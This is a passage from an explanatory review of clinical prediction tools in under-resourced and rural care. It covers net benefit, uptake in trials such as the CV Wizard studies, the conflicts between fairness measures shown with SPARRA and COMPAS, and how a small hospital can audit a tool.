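Finding 30 ill people in 60 visits also means visiting 30 healthy ones. Net benefit puts these hits and false alarms on the same scale. It uses a threshold, which is the risk at which a clinician judges acting and not acting to be equally good. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that choosing a threshold is equivalent to stating how many false alarms are acceptable for each hit. A clinician with a threshold of 20% accepts four false alarms to find one ill person, so each false alarm counts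 a quarter as much as a hit (the odds of the threshold, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25).

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

Here n is the number of patients. With 80 true positives and 180 false positives among 1,000 patients, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.035. A tool that found 35 ill people and raised no false alarms would score the same. The highest possible score is 0.1, for a tool that found all 100 ill people and flagged nobody else.

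The score means little unless it is compared with treating no one and treating everyone, the two options that need no tool. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, and treating all 1,000 people has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.125, so the tool beats both. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that clinicians can make these comparisons with simpler figures. A tool beats treating no one if its positive predictive value is above the threshold, and here the value is 31% and the threshold is 20%. It beats treating everyone if the share of ill people among unflagged patients is below the threshold, and here that share is 2.7% (20 of 740).

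A false alarm may be a greater burden in a remote place. If each one means a day of travel and lost wages, patients and staff might accept only three false alarms for every two ill people found, which corresponds to a threshold of 40%. Sending the same 260 people for a visit would then have a net benefit of 0.08 − 0.18 × 0.667 = −0.04. The tool is as accurate as before, but the clinic would do better to send nobody than to send all 260. *Preparing for the bedside*, which compares models that predict postpartum depression, keeps its risk threshold below 50% on the assumption that follow-up does minimal harm at a tolerable cost. That assumption is harder to defend where every follow-up visit takes the place of another appointment.

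Net benefit also overstates the gain when staff cannot treat everyone the tool flags, because the formula counts every ill person flagged as a benefit, even those staff never see. Counting only the people staff see changes the result considerably.

| At a 20% threshold | Ill people seen | Healthy people seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see all 260 | 80 | 180 | 0.035 |
| Staff see the 60 at highest risk | 30 | 30 | 0.023 |
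| Staff see 60 of the 260 at random | 18 | 42 | 0.008 |

The usual calculation would give 0.035 for all three clinics, more than four times the true figure for the last one.

The result is worse still if patients bear the harms of false alarms but cannot get the treatment. Suppose a nurse sees all 260 people, but only half of the 80 who are ill can reach the specialist who would treat them. The net benefit is then 0.04 − 0.045, which is slightly below zero. At this threshold, the net benefit reaches zero only if at least 56% of the ill people the tool flags receive treatment. Long journeys make that less likely. According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, 86.2% of rural US counties have no cardiologist, and people in counties without one travel 87.1 miles for care, compared with 16.3 miles elsewhere.

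### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 1,500 ophthalmologists, of whom 200 are retina specialists. Nurses at local clinics therefore photograph patients' eyes, make a first assessment and send the images to an ophthalmologist.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics where a Google system read retinal photographs. The system rejected images below a set quality, and clinics with limited resources often had trouble meeting that standard. Slow internet connections delayed results, and some patients could not easily travel to a hospital when referred. These problems are separate from how well the system recognises disease in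 a good photograph.

In a later study of the system in Thailand's national screening programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, patients could be referred for an ungradable image as well as for eye disease or poor eyesight. This puts poorly equipped clinics at a disadvantage. If one clinic produces 50 ungradable images per 1,000 patients and another produces 200, the second will refer 150 more patients per 1,000 because of ungradable images. Its patients may also find it hardest to travel.

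Beede's study identifies obstacles but does not measure how many patients went untreated because of them. It is credible partly because Google's researchers were reporting problems with their own company's system. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* places the clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces. Pathum Thani borders Bangkok, so not all of the clinics were remote, and connections and journeys could well be worse elsewhere.

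Tests of accuracy can miss such obstacles. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 gradable images from the Thai programme, which left out the ungradable photographs that cause trouble in clinics. The later study tested the system in real time on 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, and 2,412 patients (31.5%) received a referral. The accuracy figure does not depend on how many of those patients reached a specialist.

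### One heart-risk tool, two American trials

Both clinical trials in the rural review by Brown and Davis tested versions of CV Wizard, a tool from HealthPartners, a large Minnesota health system. CV Wizard estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and identifies which changes, such as better blood pressure or giving up smoking, would lower it most. When a patient qualifies, the tool alerts the staff member who prepares the patient for the visit, who can then view and print one page for the clinician and another for the patient.

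In HealthPartners' own clinics and similar ones, staff printed the tool's pages at 70% to 80% of eligible visits, and trials there found better control of blood pressure and blood sugar. *Effect of Clinical Decision Support at Community Health Centers* (Gold, Larson and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the tool in 70 clinics that serve mainly low-income patients. Fifty of the clinics were urban, although a review of rural research includes the trial. The researchers randomised 15 organisations, which ran 42 clinics with the tool and 28 without it, and followed 18,578 patients. Staff used the tool at 19.8% of eligible visits.

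| Ten-year risk at the start | Yearly change, clinics with the tool | Yearly change, control clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | +1.3 points | +1.8 points |
| 10% to below 20% | +0.6 points | +0.3 points |
| 20% or more | −1.0 points | −1.4 points |
| All patients | +0.4 points | +0.2 points |

Only the patients at lowest risk did better in the clinics with the tool. The article's discussion describes an advantage for those at highest risk, but its results show the reverse.

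Low use could shrink a real benefit towards zero, but it would not turn it into a disadvantage. A better explanation is that 15 organisations were too few for randomisation to produce similar groups. In the control clinics, 61% of patients were non-Hispanic White, compared with 35% in the others. Control patients also had a higher average risk at the start, which left more room for improvement. Gold and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but adjustment is rarely complete. The trial provides weak evidence of harm and none of an overall benefit.

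Gold and colleagues also compared patients for whom staff had used the tool at least once with similar patients at the control clinics. Among those with a starting risk of 20% or more, risk fell by 0.9 points with the tool and 0.3 points without it. But among patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, average levels improved less when staff had used the tool. Randomisation does not protect this comparison from bias, because staff decided when to use the tool and may have favoured patients who were readier to change.

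Hauschildt, Lyon-Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Adoption of shared decision-making and clinical decision support*, examined who used CV Wizard in the 42 clinics that had it. Staff used it at 27% of eligible visits, though the study counted visits differently from Gold. In the five rural clinics the rate was 37%, which implies about 24% elsewhere. With so few rural clinics, a few enthusiastic managers could account for the difference, but it is a reason not to assume that rural staff neglect such tools.

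After adjustment for other factors, staff were 26% more likely to use the tool in appointments of at least 20 minutes, but only 4% less likely to use it when the clinician was running more than ten minutes late. Use fell by about a quarter between the first months after training and the end of the study, even though the clinics had webinars, monthly feedback and wizard hats as a reminder. Of the 12 clinicians who said in a survey that they did not use the tool, half said its output was usually not ready when they went in to see the patient.

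Use within the trial also differed by patients' race and ethnicity. Staff used the tool at 38% of eligible visits by Black patients, 29% of those by White patients and 17% of those by Hispanic patients, although the patient's page was available in Spanish. These figures are unadjusted, and many Hispanic patients may have attended clinics that seldom used the tool. Whatever the cause, Hispanic patients were less likely to get any benefit the tool offered.

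The prediabetes trial took place in a more rural system, Essentia Health, which serves parts of Minnesota, North Dakota and Wisconsin. From 2016 to 2019, 24 primary care clinics used the tool and 12 continued as usual. The main outcome was the yearly change in patients' predicted risk of a heart attack or stroke. *Clinician perceptions of a clinical decision support system to reduce cardiovascular risk* (Saman, Allen and colleagues, 2022) described the overall results as forthcoming. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2016), there were 21,664 participants, and staff used the tool less than the target of 80%. Many patients also had limited access to diabetes prevention programmes because of distance or cost, according to the same entry. For those patients, a correct warning could lead to a recommendation they could not follow.

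In a survey by Saman and colleagues, 73% of the clinicians who responded from clinics with the tool said it helped improve control of patients' risks, but only 38% were satisfied with it, and most disagreed that it saved time. Fewer than half of the clinicians invited replied. For *Assessing the implementation of a clinical decision support tool in primary care*, Pratt, Saman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 clinicians, managers and other staff, who named time and competing priorities as the main barriers. Some decided not to share the results with patients who seemed unmotivated, overwhelmed or unable to make changes. Withholding results may be kind and saves time, but it can exclude people who already get the least help.

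Use can be far lower than in either trial. A project report published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2022) describes another prediabetes tool at Erie Family Health Centers, a large community health centre. Between February 2020 and August 2021, staff used it for 108 of 7,424 eligible patients, or 1.5%. The covid-19 pandemic began just as the tool was introduced, so the figure may be unusually low.

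Olchanski, Skiro and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Effect of Using Personalized Estimates of Diabetes Risk During Primary Care Visits*. Their tool uses 11 standard items from the health record and works even if some are missing. It estimates a patient's three-year risk of diabetes and how much an intensive lifestyle programme or the drug metformin would reduce it. McNulty (2026), in *EHR-based risk calculator reduces 3-year diabetes risk in patients with prediabetes*, reports that fewer patients developed diabetes when care teams had these estimates than in a matched group with usual care. Despite the matching, the first group may still have had more committed doctors or easier access to prevention programmes. The 2025 study of Smart Triage in Kenya and Uganda did involve under-resourced facilities, but it introduced the tool together with other improvements in care.

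### When the alternative is no clinician

A tool for a clinic with no prospect of being well staffed should be compared with the care available there now, not with care at a well-staffed clinic. If nobody there can read an eye photograph, patients lose nothing by getting a less accurate answer than a specialist would give. Requiring the tool to match a specialist before clinics can use it could leave patients with no answer for years, and some would go blind in the meantime.

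The running example shows how strong this argument can be. A clinic that chooses 60 of its 1,000 patients at random finds 6 ill people. Doubling the staff would raise that to 12, while using the tool with a ranked list would raise it to 30 with no extra staff. Even a much worse tool, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%, would help. It would flag 60 ill people and 270 healthy ones, and 60 visits chosen at random from that group would find about 11 ill people, nearly twice as many as with no tool. Human judgement is also imperfect. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess the eye photographs.

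The argument depends on what the clinic does now, and clinics rarely choose patients at random. An experienced nurse who selects patients by their symptoms might already find 25 ill people in 60 visits, so the tool would add only 5. The Thai clinics also had an alternative, because ophthalmologists reviewed the nurses' photographs, though slowly. A place with no clinician to diagnose patients may also have none to treat them.

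A tool can also leave some people worse off than they would be without it. In the example, the tool does not flag 20 of the 100 ill people. If staff tell them their risk is low, some who would have travelled to a hospital may stay at home. A clinic can reduce this danger by using high scores to offer extra visits and never using a low score to turn away someone with symptoms. The case for a tool is therefore strongest when it directs visits that staff would make anyway, and weaker when it replaces a clinician's assessment or becomes a reason not to hire a clinician.

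Comparing the tool with a panel of specialists cannot show whether it widens the gap. A fair test would randomise clinics that have no specialist, giving some the tool and leaving others to choose patients as they do now. A third group could spend the same money on another nurse or on transport to hospital. Researchers would follow everyone, including the people the tool did not flag, and count treatments, unnecessary journeys and outcomes such as lost sight. They would also need many more independent organisations than the 15 in the CV Wizard trial, so that the groups started out alike.

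### When nobody can check the answer

Staff with no specialist to consult may follow a tool even when it is wrong. In the American trials, though, staff ignored CV Wizard at most eligible visits. Hauschildt and colleagues found that nurses, medical assistants and other staff were only 0.28 times as likely as physicians to use it at their own visits, after adjustment for the type of visit and other factors. These figures don't measure whether staff who opened the tool believed it, and Gold and colleagues did not record what clinicians did with its advice.

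Some evidence suggests that human review does not reliably correct a tool's errors. In the 2019 study of the cost-based algorithm, doctors who reviewed the referred patients did little to correct the algorithm's racial bias, even at a large academic hospital. A nurse working alone would probably have less information to challenge a score, but the study did not include such nurses.

To measure over-reliance directly, researchers would have to give staff a set of cases, some of which the tool gets wrong, and compare their decisions with and without its answer. The Thai screening study could not do this because regional retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. That second opinion protected patients, but a clinic with no specialist would have to arrange one from elsewhere or do without.

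## Which kind of fairness should an audit test for?

An audit that compares a tool's results between groups of patients can reveal errors that staff would miss when looking at one patient at a time. But the auditor has to decide which results should match across groups, because a tool can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another.

### Four tests and one example

Calibration within each group means that patients with a score of 20% have a 20% risk, whether they are rural or urban. Equal sensitivity means that the tool flags the same share of ill patients in each group. Equal false positive rates mean that it flags the same share of healthy patients in each group, so healthy rural and urban patients are equally likely to face needless follow-up. Researchers call these last two criteria together "equalised odds" or "separation". Equal benefit means that the flags do the same amount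 of good in each group after subtracting the harm of false alarms.

Suppose a tool gives every patient a score of either 5% or 30%, and every score is exactly right. Staff flag anyone above 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score 30%, flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Score 5%, not flagged | 800 | 900 |
| Ill | 100 | 75 |
| Ill and flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% |
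| False positive rate | 15.6% | 7.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it catches 60% of ill people in group A and only 40% in group B. Fewer people in group B have a 30% risk, so more of the group's illness occurs among people with a 5% risk, who fall below the threshold.

An auditor could insist on equal sensitivity in both groups. To catch 60% of cases in group B, staff would have to flag 300 more of its members, each with a 5% risk, to find 15 more ill people. The false positive rate in group B would rise to 38%, while 800 people in group A with the same 5% risk would not be flagged. Staff could instead flag only 133 of the 200 high-risk people in group A, but that would cut sensitivity in group A to 40% and miss 20 more ill people without helping anyone in group B.

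### Why the tests conflict

The best-known dispute over this conflict concerns COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. If p is the share of a group who have the outcome and PPV is the positive predictive value, then:

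false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

Two groups with the same PPV and sensitivity must therefore have different false positive rates if p differs. In the example, a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 30% in both groups would require a false positive rate of 15.6% in group A and 11.4% in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that needs no threshold. Suppose ill people have an average score of x and healthy people an average score of y. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals p, so:

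p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which gives y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless the tool is perfect and gives every ill person a score of 1 and every healthy person a 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can be approximately fair by all three measures only if the groups have nearly equal risk or the tool predicts almost perfectly.

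When groups have the same underlying risk, a tool can pass all the tests, but it may still fail some. Suppose 10% of a third group are ill, as in group A, but their records contain so little information that the tool gives everyone the group's average risk of 10%. Those scores are calibrated, but the tool flags nobody, so its sensitivity is zero. In the Indiana covid-19 study, rural and urban patients went into hospital at almost the same rate, so a difference in overall risk cannot explain why the models had lower sensitivity for rural patients.

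### Scotland's SPARRA score

These tests can give conflicting results for real patients, as they do with SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission). This score estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the population, and general practitioners use it to choose patients for preventive care.

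In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) audited version 3 of the score, which has been in use since 2012. They took the May 2016 scores of 4.3 million people, including 713,000 with rural postcodes and 80,000 who lived on islands, and checked who had an emergency admission or died within a year. The score uses hospital records, prescriptions, age, sex and the deprivation of the patient's area, but not whether that area is rural.

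The score was well calibrated in both the rural and urban groups, which had similar score distributions. The researchers compared two error rates at every possible cut-off. The false discovery rate is the share of people at or above the cut-off who were not admitted, which is 1 minus the positive predictive value. The false omission rate is the share of people below the cut-off who were admitted. The article calls these the false positive and false negative rates, but most studies use those names for the share of people without the outcome who are flagged and the share of people with the outcome who are missed.

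| Comparison | Higher false discovery rate | Higher false omission rate | Effect of adjusting for age, sex and deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural and urban | Rural | Urban | False discovery gap almost unchanged, false omission gap smaller |
| Island and mainland | Island | Mainland | False discovery gap almost unchanged, false omission gap larger |

The article is inconsistent about the urban-rural gap in false omissions. It describes the gap as largely remaining after adjustment, but also as largely driven by age, sex and deprivation. Deprivation could well matter, since 25% of urban residents lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 4% of rural residents.

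The immediate cause of both error rates is that rural and island residents had fewer recorded admissions, whether they scored above or below the cut-off. A perfectly calibrated score would produce this pattern if rural residents' scores tended to be lower on each side of the cut-off. The score may also slightly overestimate rural risk, by too little to show clearly in a calibration check. The lower false omission rate does not mean that SPARRA catches a larger share of rural admissions, because that rate also falls when admissions are rarer.

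The rural findings come from version 3 of the tool and may not apply to version 4. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) reports that version 4 ranks patients better (a C-statistic of 0.799, against 0.781 for version 3) and is better calibrated.

### Should the errors be equal?

Thoma and colleagues argue against changing SPARRA to remove the gaps. A doctor who wants to reach the people most likely to need an emergency admission should choose those with the highest scores, wherever they live. Forcing the error rates to match would make the score worse at finding those people, and the researchers see no obvious benefit to the population's health. Some misses are also unavoidable, because accidents are hard to predict from medical records. In several groups, accidents and other external causes were overrepresented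 among low-scoring people who were admitted or died.

The example supports this argument, since equal sensitivity meant either flagging 300 low-risk people or leaving 67 high-risk people unflagged. But the argument assumes that recorded admissions measure need well. Suppose that 40 of every 100 islanders with a score of 30% need hospital care, but 10 of them stay at home because the journey is too hard. The records show 30 admissions, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. Good health and poor access to hospital would both lead to fewer recorded admissions, and the Scottish data cannot be used to separate the two. Counting deaths as events picks up some of the worst cases, but not the people who stay at home and survive. Thoma and colleagues say that their study cannot identify inequity in care. Equalising the errors would not solve this problem, because biased labels distort measured sensitivity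 too.

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, argue for error-based tests when care is scarce. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which they take to mean that people with similar medical needs should have a similar chance of being prioritised. Their claim that calibration can be perfect even if the ranking is totally wrong goes too far. Calibrated scores cannot rank a group's patients backwards, but they can fail to separate ill patients from healthy ones, as in the group where everyone scored 10%.

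The proposed measure compares rankings across groups, which separate C-statistics for each group do not. In the example, an ill person from group A outranks a healthy person from group B 76% of the time, counting ties as half, but an ill person from group B outranks a healthy person from group A only 62% of the time. If the two groups compete for the same nurse's visits, ill people in group B are more likely than those in group A to miss out on a visit.

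However, "need" here means the eventual outcome, which staff do not know when they choose whom to visit. They know only each patient's risk, such as 30% or 5%, and moving the threshold would not tell them which of the 5% patients will become ill. A sensitivity gap in a calibrated tool is therefore a better reason to collect more information about the disadvantaged group than to change its threshold.

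### Measuring benefit instead

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose comparing how well off each group is before and after a tool arrives. Ordinary net benefit is zero for every group when nobody receives treatment, even if one group has far more disease. Their version adds the share of people without the disease:

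subgroup benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the proportion by which treatment reduces the risk of harm. If treatment halves that risk, λ is 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.025 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.025 | 0.0125 | |
| With the tool | 0.9125 | 0.931 | 0.019 |

The tool has lower sensitivity in group B, so it fails the equal-sensitivity test. But it narrows the health gap between the groups, because group A has more disease and benefits more from it. If group B were instead sicker and its disease were harder to predict, as may be true of people with poor access to care, the same tool could widen the gap. The formula allows a different λ for each group, so an auditor can use a lower value for rural patients who cannot reach treatment.

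The measure was applied to volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. One comparison used a policy of choosing 5% of people at random for a diabetes prevention programme. Random selection gives every group the same sensitivity and false positive rate, so it satisfies equalised odds. The policy narrowed the gap between Asian and White participants, but only by making both groups worse off through false alarms.

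They also modelled lung cancer screening with enough scans for only 3% of people. Lowering the threshold for the most deprived fifth and raising it for everyone else increased the deprived group's benefit by up to 4.2 per 10,000 of its members, but reduced the overall benefit by up to 0.8 per 10,000 people. These figures can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The deprived group's gain amounts to about 0.8 per 10,000 people across the whole population, so everyone else loses roughly twice as much in total as the deprived group gains. A health service might accept that loss to help people who start out worse off, but it should first know how large the loss is.

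### Training a model to be fair

Developers can try to build fairness into a model by penalising differences between groups during training. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested this with 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. The outcomes included death in hospital, long stays and readmission, and the characteristics were race and ethnicity, sex and age. The researchers gradually strengthened the penalties and measured the effects within each group.

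Penalties aimed at equal error rates nearly always reduced accuracy for every group and usually worsened calibration. In one case, a penalty meant to equalise sensitivity between the sexes increased the difference. Penalties for demographic parity, which requires similar scores across groups whatever their rates of illness, had more varied effects. One raised the C-statistic for readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Pfohl and colleagues noted that other ways of imposing fairness might reduce accuracy less. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises later work in which Pfohl's group again found that building fairness into training typically did not improve performance or net benefit. The group recommended adjusting thresholds after training.

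A newer study, *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025), had better results with a method that tried to lower the miss rate in the worst-served group while preserving overall accuracy, instead of forcing all groups to match. The study used 160,016 visits to one Boston emergency department and 22,222 visits to another at a children's hospital. Across groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender, the average miss rate fell from 14.2% to 12.5% at the first hospital and from 10.8% to 10.2% at the second. A separate method reduced calibration errors. The C-statistics stayed within 0.01 of those of the original models, although the children's hospital model lost some precision at very high thresholds.

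These gains are modest and depend on hospital admission being a fair label. At the first hospital, 39% of White patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 14% of Black patients' visits. Differences in age and illness may explain much of this gap, but if doctors sent home Black patients who needed admission, the corrected model would reproduce that error in its predictions.

Adjustments made after training can also improve one kind of fairness without the other. *KAISEN* (2026) reports 48 test runs across 16 diseases. Adjusting thresholds reduced the gap in error rates every time, while recalibrating each group separately had no clear effect on it. An auditor who looked only at calibration would have recorded an improvement in the diabetes test, where recalibration reduced the average calibration error from 0.072 to 0.055, but the gap in error rates between insurance groups rose from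 0.544 to 0.561.

Correcting calibration for one group can also affect others. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues, 2026) used 8.9 million hospital admissions in Ontario, 16% of them of rural residents. Its model ranked rural and urban patients about equally well. The researchers then recalibrated the model in three separate ways, by sex, by rurality and by unstable housing. Recalibrating by housing improved calibration across all three groupings, and in some cases it worked better than recalibrating by rurality. But the calibration errors for rural patients and for those in unstable housing remained about 1.2 to 1.4 times those of the comparison groups. These ratios do not show whether the errors were large enough to change anyone's care.

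### Should rurality be an input?

A model can also use group membership directly, and the most heated debate about this is over race. An older formula for kidney function raised Black patients' results by about 16%, which made their kidneys appear healthier and delayed diagnosis and access to transplants, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. In *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) report that medical societies have removed race from tools including those for kidney function, lung function and heart risk. Two societies kept it in tools for chest surgery and bone fractures because they judged that losing accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

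Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give one reason to keep such adjustments. They studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely to report a family history of the disease and more likely not to know whether they had one, although their cancer rate was slightly higher. White participants who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of cancer than those who didn't, but a reported history made no difference among Black participants, probably in part because their information was less complete.

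A model that ignored race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race, and letting the effect of family history differ by race, improved calibration for both groups and raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66% to 74%. The C-statistic for Black participants barely changed, from 0.608 to 0.611, so the model still ranked them poorly by risk. The researchers warn that adding race can make matters worse if the outcome label is biased.

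The same applies to rurality. If rural patients' test results and past diagnoses are missing but the outcome is well recorded, adding rurality lets the model learn that an empty record is weaker evidence of low risk for them. If the outcome itself is under-recorded, the model learns to underestimate their risk. In the earlier diabetes example, adding a variable for being underserved would move the model's average prediction for underserved people towards the 6% who were diagnosed, rather than the 10% who developed the disease, and some of them would drop off the clinic's list. Adding rurality also does not guarantee equal sensitivity, since the Indiana models included it and their sensitivity was still unequal.

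Rurality has no history of false biological claims comparable to that of race, and much of what it stands for is easy to measure. Instead of a rural label, whose definition varies, a developer can use travel time, distance to the nearest hospital or the number of recent visits. Research on race suggests that direct measurements can partly replace a label. In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025), adding race to a lung-function model based on height reduced its error for Black people in UK Biobank by 47%. Once the model also included sitting height, waist size and immigration status, adding race reduced the error by only 25%. In US data, the reductions were 30% and 11%.

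However, patients may not find location more acceptable than race. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries described by Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as an input, but only 47% with a postal code. The question was not about rurality or travel time, and people may object to a postal code because it seems to reveal their income or address. A clinic that uses location should still explain why. In the same survey, 88% accepted the use of race if their clinician explained the reason.

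### Matching the test to the decision

*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes the choice of a fairness measure as a policy decision whose trade-offs differ between critical care and screening. The choice should depend mainly on what happens to a patient after a correct flag, a false alarm or a miss.

| Decision | Main test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a preventive drug above a set risk | Calibration in each group, especially near the threshold | Each patient needs an accurate estimate of their own risk |
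| Sending people home from an emergency department | Sensitivity in each group | A miss can be fatal |
| Calling people in for a long or costly journey | False positive rate in each group | Healthy people bear the cost |
| Filling a fixed number of nurse visits | Calibration in each group, then ranking across groups | Patients whose risk is underestimated lose places to others |
| Starting or continuing a screening programme | Benefit in each group | Patients gain only if they can get treatment |

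Calibration is a sensible first check for all of these decisions, because if the same score stands for different risks in different groups, a single threshold will select patients at different levels of risk. For sensitivity, a minimum for every group is usually better than strict equality. For example, a hospital could require the tool to catch at least 85% of sepsis cases among both rural and urban patients. Making the tool worse for urban patients would not help meet that standard, and a tool that caught 88% of cases in one group and 94% in the other would pass.

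An auditor who suspects that the records miss many ill people should first measure the outcome in another way. For SPARRA, researchers could ask a random sample of islanders whether they had needed to go to hospital in the past year but had not gone, and compare their answers with those of mainland residents who had the same scores.

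## How can a site with few patients audit a tool?

An audit checks whether a tool's risk estimates for one site's patients are good enough to support a particular decision. It has nine steps.

| Step | What staff need |
|---|---|
| 1. State the decision the tool serves | Agreement among the people who will act on it |
| 2. Compare the label with the need it stands for | The developer's definition of the label |
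| 3. Compare the training patients with local ones | The developer's description and a summary of local records |
| 4. Count missing inputs | Local records |
| 5. Run the tool silently on local patients | The tool, and time for outcomes to occur |
| 6. Measure discrimination, calibration and errors, overall and by group | Many recorded outcomes |
| 7. Review missed cases by hand | A few hours of a clinician's time |
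| 8. Decide to use, adjust or reject the tool | Minimum standards, set in advance |
| 9. Set a date to repeat the audit | Records that staff keep up to date |

Only step 6 needs many patients. A small hospital can do the other steps about as well as a large one, and should rely on them more heavily.

Several published methods help. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) draws on work with dozens of organisations, many already using biased algorithms. According to Medical Device Network's summary, an organisation lists its algorithms, screens them for bias, adjusts or scraps the biased ones, and sets up structures to prevent new problems. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general audit method for AI systems. It includes failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique in which staff list and rank the ways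 a process could fail. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for judging prediction models and the studies that test them. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) adds a checklist to use before buying a tool and a tiered approach for small health systems, though most of its evidence concerns bias against Black patients.

### What staff can check before scoring anyone

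A useful statement of the decision specifies the patients, the action and the person who will take it, such as "Which of today's discharged patients should the nurse call this week?" These details also determine which kind of fairness matters most. Liu and colleagues recommend writing down the tool's intended impact as well as its intended use, because two hospitals may want different things from the same tool. Staff should also list any outcome that must never happen, such as sending home a patient with untreated sepsis.

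Staff can then rank the possible failures. In an audit of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays, the auditor scored each failure from 1 to 4 for both severity and frequency. A frequency score of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. At a rural hospital whose laboratory closes at night, a missing blood result might score 4 on both. Liu and colleagues warn that such scores only rank risks by priority and do not measure safety.

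For the second step, staff write the label and the need side by side. A readmission tool may predict a return to the same hospital, while the need is to prevent a setback at home. The study of the cost-based algorithm showed how much harm a gap between the two can cause. A small sample is often enough to find a large gap. Suppose a hospital's records show that 10% of patients return within 30 days. A nurse phones 50 patients chosen at random and learns that five went to a different hospital instead. The true share could be anywhere from 3% to 22%, but this rough result suggests that the records may miss about half of all returns.

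The PROBAST+AI checklist is most useful for comparing the training patients with local ones. It has 34 questions, 16 on how developers built a model and 18 on how researchers tested it, covering participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. An assessor also judges whether the participants, predictors and outcomes match the intended use. Someone at a small hospital can answer most of the questions from published articles. In the checklist, "risk of bias" means systematic error in a model's reported performance, so a study with a low risk of bias can still describe a tool that works badly for rural patients.

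If the developer has published little, Liu and colleagues advise asking for a datasheet, which describes how the developer collected, processed and labelled the data. They consider this more practical than asking for the training data, which are often commercially valuable and reveal little about errors in use. The STANDING Together recommendations also promote transparency about health datasets. An auditor can use differences between the training and local patients to decide what to check, but the study of 179 intensive care hospitals found that such differences predict poorly whether a tool will fail.

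To count missing inputs, staff list each input the tool uses and calculate the share of patients missing it, separately for day and night and for nearby and distant patients. They also need to know how the tool handles a missing value. Some tools give no score, and others fill in a normal or average value, which can make a sick patient look healthy.

An input can also be present but mean something different. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours in which the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% between clinicians, partly because some asked more thoroughly than others. In another example, a model appeared to detect hip fractures with a C-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients matched on characteristics such as age and sex, as well as on the scanner used and the urgency of the order, the C-statistic fell to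 0.52. The model's predictions had depended almost entirely on who gets which X-ray rather than on signs of a fracture, so a hospital with a single scanner could expect much worse results.

### The silent run

In a silent run, the tool scores patients but staff do not see the scores, and the hospital later checks which patients had the outcome. If staff acted on the scores, a patient whose outcome they prevented would look like a false alarm. Dutta and colleagues used this design to test the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham.

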